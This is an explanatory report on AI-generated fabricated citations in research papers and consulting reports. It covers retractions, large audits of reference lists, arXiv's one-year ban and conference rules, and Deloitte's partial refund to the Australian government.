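Biomedical researchers can check that a source exists much more easily than litigants who cannot afford Westlaw. They can look up most papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index. Journals expect them to get their references right, and an editor who finds a fabricated citation can reject the paper or, if the journal has already published it, correct or retract it. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice that readers should no longer rely on it.

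### How a formatting job went wrong

On July 6, 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary about immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. Iftach Shaked of Ariel University in Israel and a colleague at Tel Aviv University had published it nine months earlier. The journalists 李 and 梅 (2026) describe the retraction notice in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"). The editors had found citations they could not verify. The authors admitted that they gave Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, the PubMed ID numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and had it turn the numbers into formatted references. They did not check the result before submitting. The commentary had fewer than 20 references, and most of them do not appear in public databases.

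A PubMed ID is a serial number for one record in the index. It contains no information about the paper's authors, title or journal, so the only way to find them from the number is to look it up. Anyone can do this by typing the number into PubMed, which can also produce the formatted reference. A language model that does not look up the number has to make up these details. That is probably what happened here, since a lookup would have returned real papers, even if some were the wrong ones.

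In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz had asked ChatGPT to find cases. The PNAS authors already had their sources, or at least the ID numbers, and wanted help with what looked like a clerical task. Someone who would never ask a chatbot for evidence might still let it tidy a reference list and see no reason to check the list afterwards. Checking all 15 references, at a minute each, would have taken 15 minutes.

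The authors had also used AI to generate the commentary's figure, which PNAS forbids unless the software is itself the subject of the research. It is therefore unclear from the retraction whether PNAS would have retracted the commentary for its references alone.

Other researchers have blamed formatting too. Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (2026) quotes an author named Young as saying he relied on AI to format a paper's citations. The publisher, PLOS, retracted the paper in February 2026 because, among other problems, several citations did not support the statements they were attached to. A formatting tool could have caused this by swapping one real paper for another, but PLOS also raised concerns about the methods and data, which formatting cannot explain.

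Copying ready-made reference entries without checking them seems to be common. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% did this.

### What journals ask of authors, editors and reviewers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. ICMJE holds the people who submit AI-assisted material responsible for it and tells them to review the output carefully, because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position and adds that software cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

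ICMJE's rules require every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes ensuring that questions about its accuracy are investigated and resolved. The rules don't require each author to look up every reference. One author can check the list for the whole team, as long as the others accept responsibility for any errors that author misses. The preprint server arXiv goes further and penalizes every author if a paper contains fabricated references.

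A senior author can face consequences for a junior colleague's references. In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of its references. According to 李 and 梅, the first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author, a professor, asked for the retraction. He also stepped down as associate dean, and the university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures.

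Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, described its policy in an interview with the journalist 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. Authors bear final responsibility for the accuracy of what they report, including the references. When a paper arrives, software looks for references that no database confirms. Editors make further checks later and investigate any reference they suspect does not exist. Kleinert said the software cannot reliably detect the most realistic fakes, so the journal still depends on editors and on peer review by outside experts.

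Peer reviewers mainly judge whether the methods and conclusions are sound and whether the authors have overlooked important earlier work. They often recognize the main papers in their field, but they are not usually expected to look up every reference. A fabricated citation can also be very hard to spot by reading. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, reproduce a citation to a paper that does not exist. It names three psychologists who have published together, and the paper's supposed subject is one that the first of them studies. The journal is real, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the link begins the way that journal's links do.

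Journals agree that authors are responsible, but they respond differently when an editor finds a fabricated citation before publication. The table combines Kleinert's answers with those that editors and publishers gave Naddaf and Quill.

| Journal, publisher or conference | Response to a fabricated citation in a submission |
|---|---|
| *Lancet* journals | Reject the paper, even after first accepting it, and perhaps contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread |
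| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal | Rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting it |
| International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026 | Rejected every paper in which it confirmed one |

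Authors rejected by one journal can submit to another, whether or not they fix the reference. Kleinert said publishers need to agree on how to handle these citations, so there was no common rule as of July 2026.

### When the authors are the editors

In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in the journal about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

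The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details to verify the references. Their answers did not resolve its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on November 12, about two months after Retraction Watch first reported the problem (*Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

Taylor & Francis required the authors to show that their sources were real, much as the Fifth Circuit did with Heather Hersh, so it did not have to prove that anyone had used AI. Editors are supposed to catch what authors miss, but here the authors were also the editors, so the check had to come from outside.

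Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes an earlier case at a Springer Nature journal. An article in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* criticized websites where readers point out flaws in published papers. Five of its 17 references did not appear to exist, and one of those credited a founder of Retraction Watch. The article's last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, was also the journal's editor-in-chief. He said his co-authors had asked ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes. Schwartz had similarly asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

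### An audit of 111 million references

These cases came to light because somebody looked. Two large audits from May 2026 estimate how many fabricated references nobody had noticed.

Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and four colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Their software searched for each title in two large databases of academic work and found a match for 95.1% of the references. They used a language model to remove non-academic references, such as news articles, and to correct titles the software had misread. That cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

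Some real references still had no match, because a database did not include the source or the software misread the entry. To account for this, the researchers measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT. It was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the ordinary error rate and attributed any later excess to AI. Suppose 1% of references had no match before and 1.3% have none now. In a million references, 13,000 would be unmatched, and the researchers would attribute 3,000 of them to AI without identifying which ones.

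| Collection | Papers examined | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

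Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, a free archive of mostly peer-reviewed articles. Its rate was low, but it publishes far more references than the others.

The team estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for all of 2025. The data stop in August, so the estimate includes a projection for the last four months. The method also assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed the same without AI. If authors began to cite more obscure sources after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate is too high.

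Other features of the method push the estimate down. It looks only for invented titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, so a fake can pass once enough authors have copied it. The team considers its total a lower bound. Its case that AI is responsible is fairly strong, because fabricated references were more common in fields and individual papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use.

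### A few errors in many papers

The team found that this increase came mostly from papers with a few unmatched references, rather than from a handful of authors with almost entirely fake reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The PNAS commentary, with most of its references missing, is therefore unusual. A more typical case is a paper with one false reference out of 30, which a spot check would probably miss, as with court filings.

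The audit also has some evidence on whether more authors means more checking, which the court rulings on co-signers could not provide. Papers by one author or a small team had substantially higher rates of fabricated references than those by larger teams. Larger teams may be more likely to include someone who checks, but they may also have more experienced members or use AI differently, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Experience seems to matter. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without them.

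### What moderators and peer reviewers catch

arXiv's moderators screen preprints before posting them, and the team had access to 30,981 that they had rejected. In August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check references, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults that tend to accompany fabrication. The team estimated that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv still got through.

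To test whether journals catch fabricated references, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions.

This sample contains only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so the 85.3% leaves out any papers that journals rejected because of their references. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking software company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many suspicious citations in submissions as in published work. He infers that publishers catch a large proportion of them. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, and authors may submit the same bad paper to several journals, which would inflate the figure for submissions. Still, both findings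 can be true if journals reject many of the worst papers but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

Some editors check references. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to flag references that only partly match a known publication, then looks those up herself. She did not do this before 2025.

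Reviewers would need a lot of time to look up every reference. The articles in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, a reviewer would have to look up about 370, the reference lists of about seven papers, to find one fake. At two minutes each, that would take more than 12 hours. Authors can do the same check much faster because they should already have the cited papers open.

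Science also has no opposing lawyer with a reason to check citations. The nearest equivalent may be the researcher whose name appears in a fake one. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognize the reference. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. When a fake citation credits an invented author, there is no such researcher to object.

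### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who leads an AI research team at Columbia University, began the second audit after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into his work. He told Fortune (2026) that he felt "deeply embarrassed" and wondered what was happening to people who knew less about AI.

In *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues scanned 2,471,758 PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They examined only references with a PubMed ID, which were 97.1 million of the 125.6 million total. Their software looked for references that did not match a real paper and used AI to set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles. Unlike Zhao's team, they identified individual fabricated references, finding 4,046 in 2,810 articles.

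The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The last figure covers a short period, but it continues the trend.

These numbers are almost certainly too low. The team tested how often a flagged reference was fabricated but, as Practical Neurology points out, not how many fabrications the software missed. The audit also excluded references without a PubMed ID, which probably matters even more because a paper that does not exist often has no ID. It could not determine whether AI, deliberate fraud or paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers) had produced the fakes.

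In a third, smaller study, *Nature* journalists Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 of those 100 cited a work that did not seem to exist.

| | Yin and co-authors | *Fabricated citations* | Naddaf and Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Preprints and biomedical articles, 2020 to August 2025 | Biomedical articles, 2023 to February 2026 | Articles, chapters and conference papers from five large publishers, 2025 |
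| Method | Count unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | Identify individual false references that have a PubMed ID | Screen with AI and check the 100 worst by hand |
| Main result | 146,932 false references in 2025 | 4,046 false references in just over three years | 65 publications with at least one false reference |
| Share of publications affected | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection | 0.22% in 2025 | At least 1.6% |

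The *Nature* figure is about seven times the *Lancet* figure for the same year. One sample covers all subjects and the other only biomedicine, but much of the gap probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's narrower search. All three studies checked only whether cited sources exist, and Zhao's team believes that misrepresented sources are more common than invented ones.

### Correct or retract?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit and quoted by Retraction Watch, they write that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for the whole paper. They also hope retractions will make other authors check more carefully.

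COPE's 2019 retraction guidelines were narrower, advising against retraction when the main findings are still reliable and a correction would fix the error. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper when its authors can document how the error arose, for example in a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. He said these references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

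The journal corrected the dental paper that miscited Cabanac, replacing the faulty citation with his real preprint. The paper's authors had used ChatGPT to suggest references, and one of them, Brett Duane, said that a corrupted citation was introduced during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. Cabanac compares a paper with hallucinated citations to a plane with nonexistent bolts. He wants publishers to issue a warning promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

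Whether a paper with false references should be retracted depends largely on what those references do in the paper. If a clinical trial with 2,000 patients has one false reference in its introduction, supporting a remark about how common the disease is, retracting the trial would tell doctors not to rely on results that may be sound. In a literature review, by contrast, the cited papers are the evidence. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that nonexistent references in a review can amount to fabricated data if they directly support its findings. The PNAS commentary reported no experiments of its own, so without most of its references, readers had little to rely on.

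Correction seems the better default for papers like the trial, but the journal should do more than replace the one reference that someone noticed. A fabricated citation is evidence that the authors did not check their list, and perhaps that they did not read some of the real papers on it. The journal can ask them to supply every source and show that it supports the claim it is cited for. Authors who did the work properly should be able to do that in a day or two. If the authors cannot, as with the editorial at Taylor & Francis, the case for retraction becomes much stronger.

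Automatic retraction would also be hard to carry out. Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain invalid references. Journals retracted a little over 10,000 papers in 2023, which was a record at the time.

So far most authors have faced neither penalty. When the *Lancet* audit appeared, publishers had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected articles, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had acted on about 45. Some of the articles were only a few months old, and PNAS took nine months to act on its commentary, so the share corrected or retracted may rise now that publishers can look for affected articles.

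## arXiv's one-year ban and other rules for submitting papers

Journals that find a fabricated citation usually act against the paper. arXiv, the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, can also ban the authors for a year. Its volunteer moderators do not peer-review submissions.

### What counts as incontrovertible evidence

Thomas Dietterich (2026), chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the one-year ban on X on May 14. He cited arXiv's Code of Conduct, which makes each author fully responsible for the whole paper, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. arXiv imposes the ban when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model produced. His examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from the experiments.

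Authors may still use AI if they report any significant use. According to Dietterich's thread, they are responsible for incorrect references, among other faults, but a ban requires proof that they did not check. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) instead gives the impression that any incorrect reference in AI-written text can lead to a ban.

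arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that examples of such proof include fake references and the model's own comments. The magazine describes the ban as a way to enforce existing rules. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been penalizing authors for various violations, but until recently had no standard penalty for careless use of AI. It was now publicizing one as a deterrent.

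### How arXiv finds and suspends authors

A detection algorithm picks out papers that need a closer look, and readers can file a Code of Conduct complaint about a paper already posted on arXiv. One offence is enough for a ban. If moderators find the evidence, a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, according to The Next Web (2026).

The Next Web also wrote that arXiv could enforce the rule without an AI-detection system. arXiv does use one, but only to choose papers for scrutiny. That protects careful authors whose prose looks machine-written, because moderators will not find a fake reference in their papers. Careless authors still face unequal risk, since the software may flag some writing styles more often than others. When a critic on X predicted that arXiv would go easy on well-connected researchers, Dietterich agreed that the software and the moderators could both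 be biased, and invited researchers to study the problem.

Authors can appeal. arXiv's general guidance, *Appealing a moderation decision*, rules out repeated requests that add no information. Someone wrongly accused of inventing a source can easily provide new information by producing the source.

Accounts differ on what happens after the year ends. Dietterich wrote that a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's later papers before arXiv will take them, and he gave no end date for this requirement. The blog Economist Writing Every Day (2026) objected that this is essentially a lifetime ban from posting preprints, since the point of a preprint is to share work before peer review. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder policy, under which a suspended author can ask for reinstatement and arXiv will in some cases ask to see peer-reviewed work first. After three such papers, he said, arXiv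 typically lifts the restriction.

Peer review is a weak test of references, as the audit of bioRxiv preprints showed. But requiring it makes a suspended author convince someone outside arXiv that the work is worth reading, which saves the moderators some effort.

Neither Dietterich's thread nor Sigurðsson's interview gives the number of authors arXiv has suspended so far, so outsiders cannot work out how likely it is to suspend someone who posts a fabricated citation.

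### Co-authors, unwilling authors and very large teams

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so one person's fake reference can lead to a ban for everyone on the paper. Sigurðsson made two exceptions.

People listed as authors without their agreement are not responsible for the paper. Dietterich called adding someone without their knowledge major misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the universities or other institutions involved. Proving who agreed is difficult. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich whether he would be banned if a stranger put his name on an AI-generated paper. A guilty co-author could also falsely claim not to have known about the paper, and arXiv does not settle authorship disputes within a team. Another researcher suggested that arXiv ask every listed author to confirm before it posts a paper, which would deal with both problems.

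The other exception is for collaborations with thousands of members, which are common in particle physics. arXiv would let the collaboration find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance. It would still inspect that member's later submissions closely and might impose its own suspension. Sigurðsson said that members had sometimes skipped their collaboration's internal approval, and that outsiders had listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

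### Does one false reference discredit the whole paper?

Dietterich argues that authors who left in a fake reference did not check the model's output, and so "we can't trust anything in the paper". He asked, in comments to Nature, what else authors are not checking if they are not checking such simple things. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of error and on who made it.

A single fake reference can be strong evidence, though not proof, that an author did not check the rest of the paper carefully. If a paper's only author cites an article that doesn't exist, that author cannot have read it, and trying to open it would have revealed the problem. As a hypothetical example, if 800 of 1,000 such authors check their work carefully and 200 do not, and a fake reference gets into 1% of the careful authors' papers and 20% of the others', then 8 papers by careful authors and 40 by careless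 ones would contain a fake reference. About 83% of the papers with a fake reference would therefore come from careless authors.

It also matters whether readers can check the rest of the paper. They can follow a mathematical proof step by step, but they depend much more on the authors' care when the paper reports experimental data.

A garbled title is much weaker evidence that nobody read the source. Tay tested 100 references from two academic search tools and found that all the suspicious ones led to real works. One title, "Cite Unseen", had come out as "Unseen". An author could read that paper closely and still end up with the wrong title by exporting the reference and not proofreading the list.

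Many errors fall between these two. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes a classification that ranges from a single changed word in a title to a completely invented author list. A real title with four invented authors points strongly to a language model, since people and reference software rarely make that mistake. Dietterich's examples do not cover such cases, so moderators have to judge them. They could reasonably ask whether a person or an ordinary reference manager could plausibly have made the same error.

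The argument is weakest for a large team. One of a paper's 40 authors might add a false reference the night before submission, after the other 39 had run the experiments properly and read the previous draft with care. The reference would show that one author was careless and that the team did not check the final list, but it would be poor evidence about measurements that other people made. Under joint responsibility, all 40 could still lose access to arXiv for a year. Sigurðsson's exception is for teams of thousands, and he did not say how large a team must be to qualify.

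Researchers who co-author many papers face the greatest risk. If each paper has a 0.5% chance of containing a fake reference that another author added, a researcher who co-authors 20 papers a year has about a 10% chance each year of having their name on at least one paper with a fake reference.

Even where the argument succeeds, it only justifies rejecting the paper. The case for suspending its authors is practical. Sigurðsson wrote on social media that arXiv added the penalty largely to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly submitting such material. An author who risks only a rejection can replace the fake reference and try again the next day.

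### Is the penalty too harsh?

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. He told Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, that economics papers pass back and forth between many co-authors, so errors can be introduced. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes his objection that an author may be unable to verify a citation because the source is in a foreign language or too technical, even though a co-author understands it.

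That would be a good objection to a rule requiring every author to check that the sources support the claims they are cited for. For references, the ban requires only checking that the source exists, which an author can do without understanding it. One author can do this for the whole team, and joint responsibility gives the others a reason to make sure someone does.

Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher in the Netherlands, was more concerned about copy-and-paste mistakes. Papers are long, he argued, and a stray prompt can end up in the supplementary material of good work. He called permanent consequences for one lapse absurd. If arXiv does lift the restriction after three peer-reviewed papers, the consequences are not permanent, but a one-year ban can still hurt a researcher. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer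 science and AI, simply having a paper on arXiv can confer status. A doctoral student looking for a job probably has more to lose than a professor with a long publication list.

Others think the penalty is fair or too light. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, said references are now so easy to check that authors who don't check them cannot be trusted with their data. Stephen Vainker, a teacher who has reported suspected fakes in education journals, considers a one-year ban the absolute minimum.

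A one-year ban seems defensible for a sole author who cites an invented paper, but it is hard to justify for the 39 co-authors in the example. The judge in the Kansas patent case based each lawyer's sanction on that lawyer's part in the faulty briefs and spared the most junior lawyer. arXiv could similarly suspend whoever added the reference and whoever submitted the paper, and warn the others.

### Can arXiv enforce it?

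Richardson also doubted that arXiv could apply the ban at scale. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and he expected thousands of papers with hallucinated references a year. Yin and co-authors, who include arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, estimated that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. If the affected papers had three each, that is about 1,120 papers. If each case took half an hour, the work would take about 560 hours a month, or three or four full-time staff. Richardson warned that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the others will have little reason to stop.

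Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban, which she saw as aimed mainly at paper mills and not at legitimate authors. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature of "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, arXiv could greatly reduce that material by suspending relatively few people. Suspensions would do less to reduce fabricated references, because Yin's team found that most of these were spread across many papers, with only one or two in each.

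Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI help with peer review, argued that a banned researcher will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that arXiv still has no obligation to post irresponsible work, and that platforms need to cooperate.

arXiv could also prevent some of these errors without punishing anyone. The physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026) supports the ban but asks why arXiv's authors still type references as free text. Particle physicists can already copy them from a database called INSPIRE. If arXiv required almost every citation to link to a real paper, its system could reject one that led nowhere, much as Ontario's courts require links to published judgments.

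### A limit on submissions

The number of submissions makes all of this harder. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

On October 1, arXiv limited submitters to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active submissions at a time. Dietterich explained that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up too much of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). Before the ban, arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

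The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the limit applies to the person who submits the paper, not to all its authors. Members of large collaborations can therefore take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Monthly growth had averaged about 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the limit, but submissions did not fall immediately.

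### Machine-learning conferences

In machine learning and other parts of computer science, the most prestigious place to publish is often a conference, which reviews papers much as a journal does. Fabricated references get past conference reviewers too. The Decoder reports that hallucinated citations have appeared in peer-reviewed papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and ACL, which covers language processing. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found more than 50 hallucinated citations in submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

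Tay cites two broader counts. A study called GhostCite found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from top AI and security venues between 2020 and 2025, or about 600 papers, with a sharp rise in the last year. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with such citations at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, almost all from 2025.

ICLR's penalty is to reject the submission. This is severe for the paper, because its authors must wait for another conference, but it does not affect their other work. In the example with 40 authors, each would have one paper rejected instead of being barred from posting preprints for a year. Rejection seems fairer to co-authors who could not have known about the problem, but it deters repeat offenders less, because they can send their next paper elsewhere.

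Both penalties also rely on hallucinated references as evidence, and Miller predicted in June 2026 that these would be gone within a few years, or even months. If he is right, arXiv will less often have incontrovertible evidence that authors pasted in AI text without reading it. Sigurðsson similarly argued that detection tools have a short useful life because AI improves and authors adapt.

### STOC 2027 asks authors to explain their work

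For its 2026 conference, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors feedback from an AI tool to help them find mathematical mistakes before submitting (*Experimental Program*). For 2027, its program committee is asking people to show that they understand their own papers. The committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

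STOC allows each author at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a weak paper can hurt their reputations even if STOC rejects it. Each submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The video tests whether authors understand their own argument, which a reference check cannot do. An AI-written paper may have a perfect reference list and still contain an argument that none of its authors can follow. Someone who has to explain on camera why the main step of a proof works is likely to notice if they don't know. The video does not test whether the references are real, but anyone can look them up once the submission is public.

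An author could still read out a script that an AI wrote. Because only one author has to appear, a team of ten can pass even if nine of them do not understand the paper, whereas arXiv holds all ten responsible for its contents. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the number in earlier years. Ten minutes of questions on each would take nearly 280 hours.

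## Those who sell the text or the tool: consultants and AI companies

arXiv and the conferences can act only against the people who submit a paper. A client who pays for a report can demand money back from the firm that wrote it, as the Australian government did with the consulting firm Deloitte in 2025. It is less clear whether the company that makes an AI tool owes anything to those harmed by its errors. One American court has ruled on a false statement by ChatGPT, and another is considering whether OpenAI must answer for a litigant's ChatGPT-written filings.

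### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review independently whether the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework is the system for penalizing welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, was 237 pages long. Newsday puts the price at A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

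Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic, noticed Deloitte's false references and raised the alarm. On August 22 a journalist sent a list of them to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The list appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). Deloitte had cited two books it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but she confirmed that neither exists. An article it attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Deloitte also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support advice about software design, although Carney had argued in it against excessive conditions on welfare.

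The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge, in its account of a case Deanna Amato brought against the government. Rudge thought this was worse than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law.

In a September 2 letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors arose. After the review was finished, staff gave AI tools the source list and draft citations and used them to complete the citations in the right style. They also used AI to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case. The tools were ChatGPT and an in-house program that ran on OpenAI's models. Like the researchers whose commentary PNAS retracted, the consultants already had their sources and wanted help with a clerical task.

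Deloitte wrote that it had trained the whole team to check AI output against the sources, and that the team's review had caught some but not all of the errors. Six weeks later its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte sent the department a corrected version on September 26, after a review directed by its chief risk officer. It had fixed the references, rewritten the Amato summary and added a note on its use of generative AI. According to its covering letter, the note recorded a use of AI that the department had approved in advance, to analyse computer code. Deloitte's list of changes did not include a disclosure of the formatting and summarizing that had caused the errors.

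The firm insisted that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for the findings that came from the code. But if Deloitte could replace the legal references without changing any conclusions, the conclusions can't have depended much on those references. Rudge made a similar point in AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, calling the references "tokens of legitimacy" that Deloitte had cited but not read.

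### What the contract gave the buyer

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the payment was for a report that met professional quality standards, and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She also disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told her department what caused the errors. She said Deloitte had apologized for badly transcribed citations but had not mentioned AI.

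In October, Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would give a partial refund. If Deloitte repaid the sum Rishniw demanded, the government recovered about 22% of the price. Senator Barbara Pocock wanted a full refund.

A buyer with a contract does not have to settle some of the questions that courts consider. Rishniw did not have to show that anyone at Deloitte had acted in bad faith or identify the employee at fault. It was enough that the report fell short of what the firm had agreed to deliver. Deloitte also had to pay despite its training, whereas similar precautions helped the law firms in Alabama and Delaware avoid sanctions.

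The contract still left the buyer to discover the errors. The department published the report without noticing them, and might never have asked for a refund if Rudge had not recognized his colleagues' names. It had hired Deloitte partly for technical skills it may have lacked, but anyone on its staff could have searched a library catalogue for Crawford's books. Rishniw did not ask Deloitte how it had verified the citations until after Rudge had found the errors. A buyer could require that explanation, along with a link to each source or a copy of it, before making the last payment.

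A refund also helps no one except the buyer. Crawford had no contract with Deloitte, and neither did the welfare recipients whose payments depend on the system. Even the buyer may get nothing back. When Fortune (2025) reported in November on suspected AI fabrications in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada, there was no public word of a refund.

### The terms of use

AI companies usually avoid the kind of promise Deloitte made. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and tells them to evaluate its output. Users also agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

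Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI's policies have also prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that OpenAI had mainly changed the wording of its policies, and that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. Some lawyers had thought the change stopped ChatGPT from giving legal advice.

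Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specializes in AI, told Bloomberg Government that the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. The terms also make it harder to sue for malpractice, because a client normally has to show that someone agreed to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, doubted that the terms would be a sufficient defence. He expected them mostly to hurt self-represented litigants, who will keep asking ChatGPT for legal help anyway.

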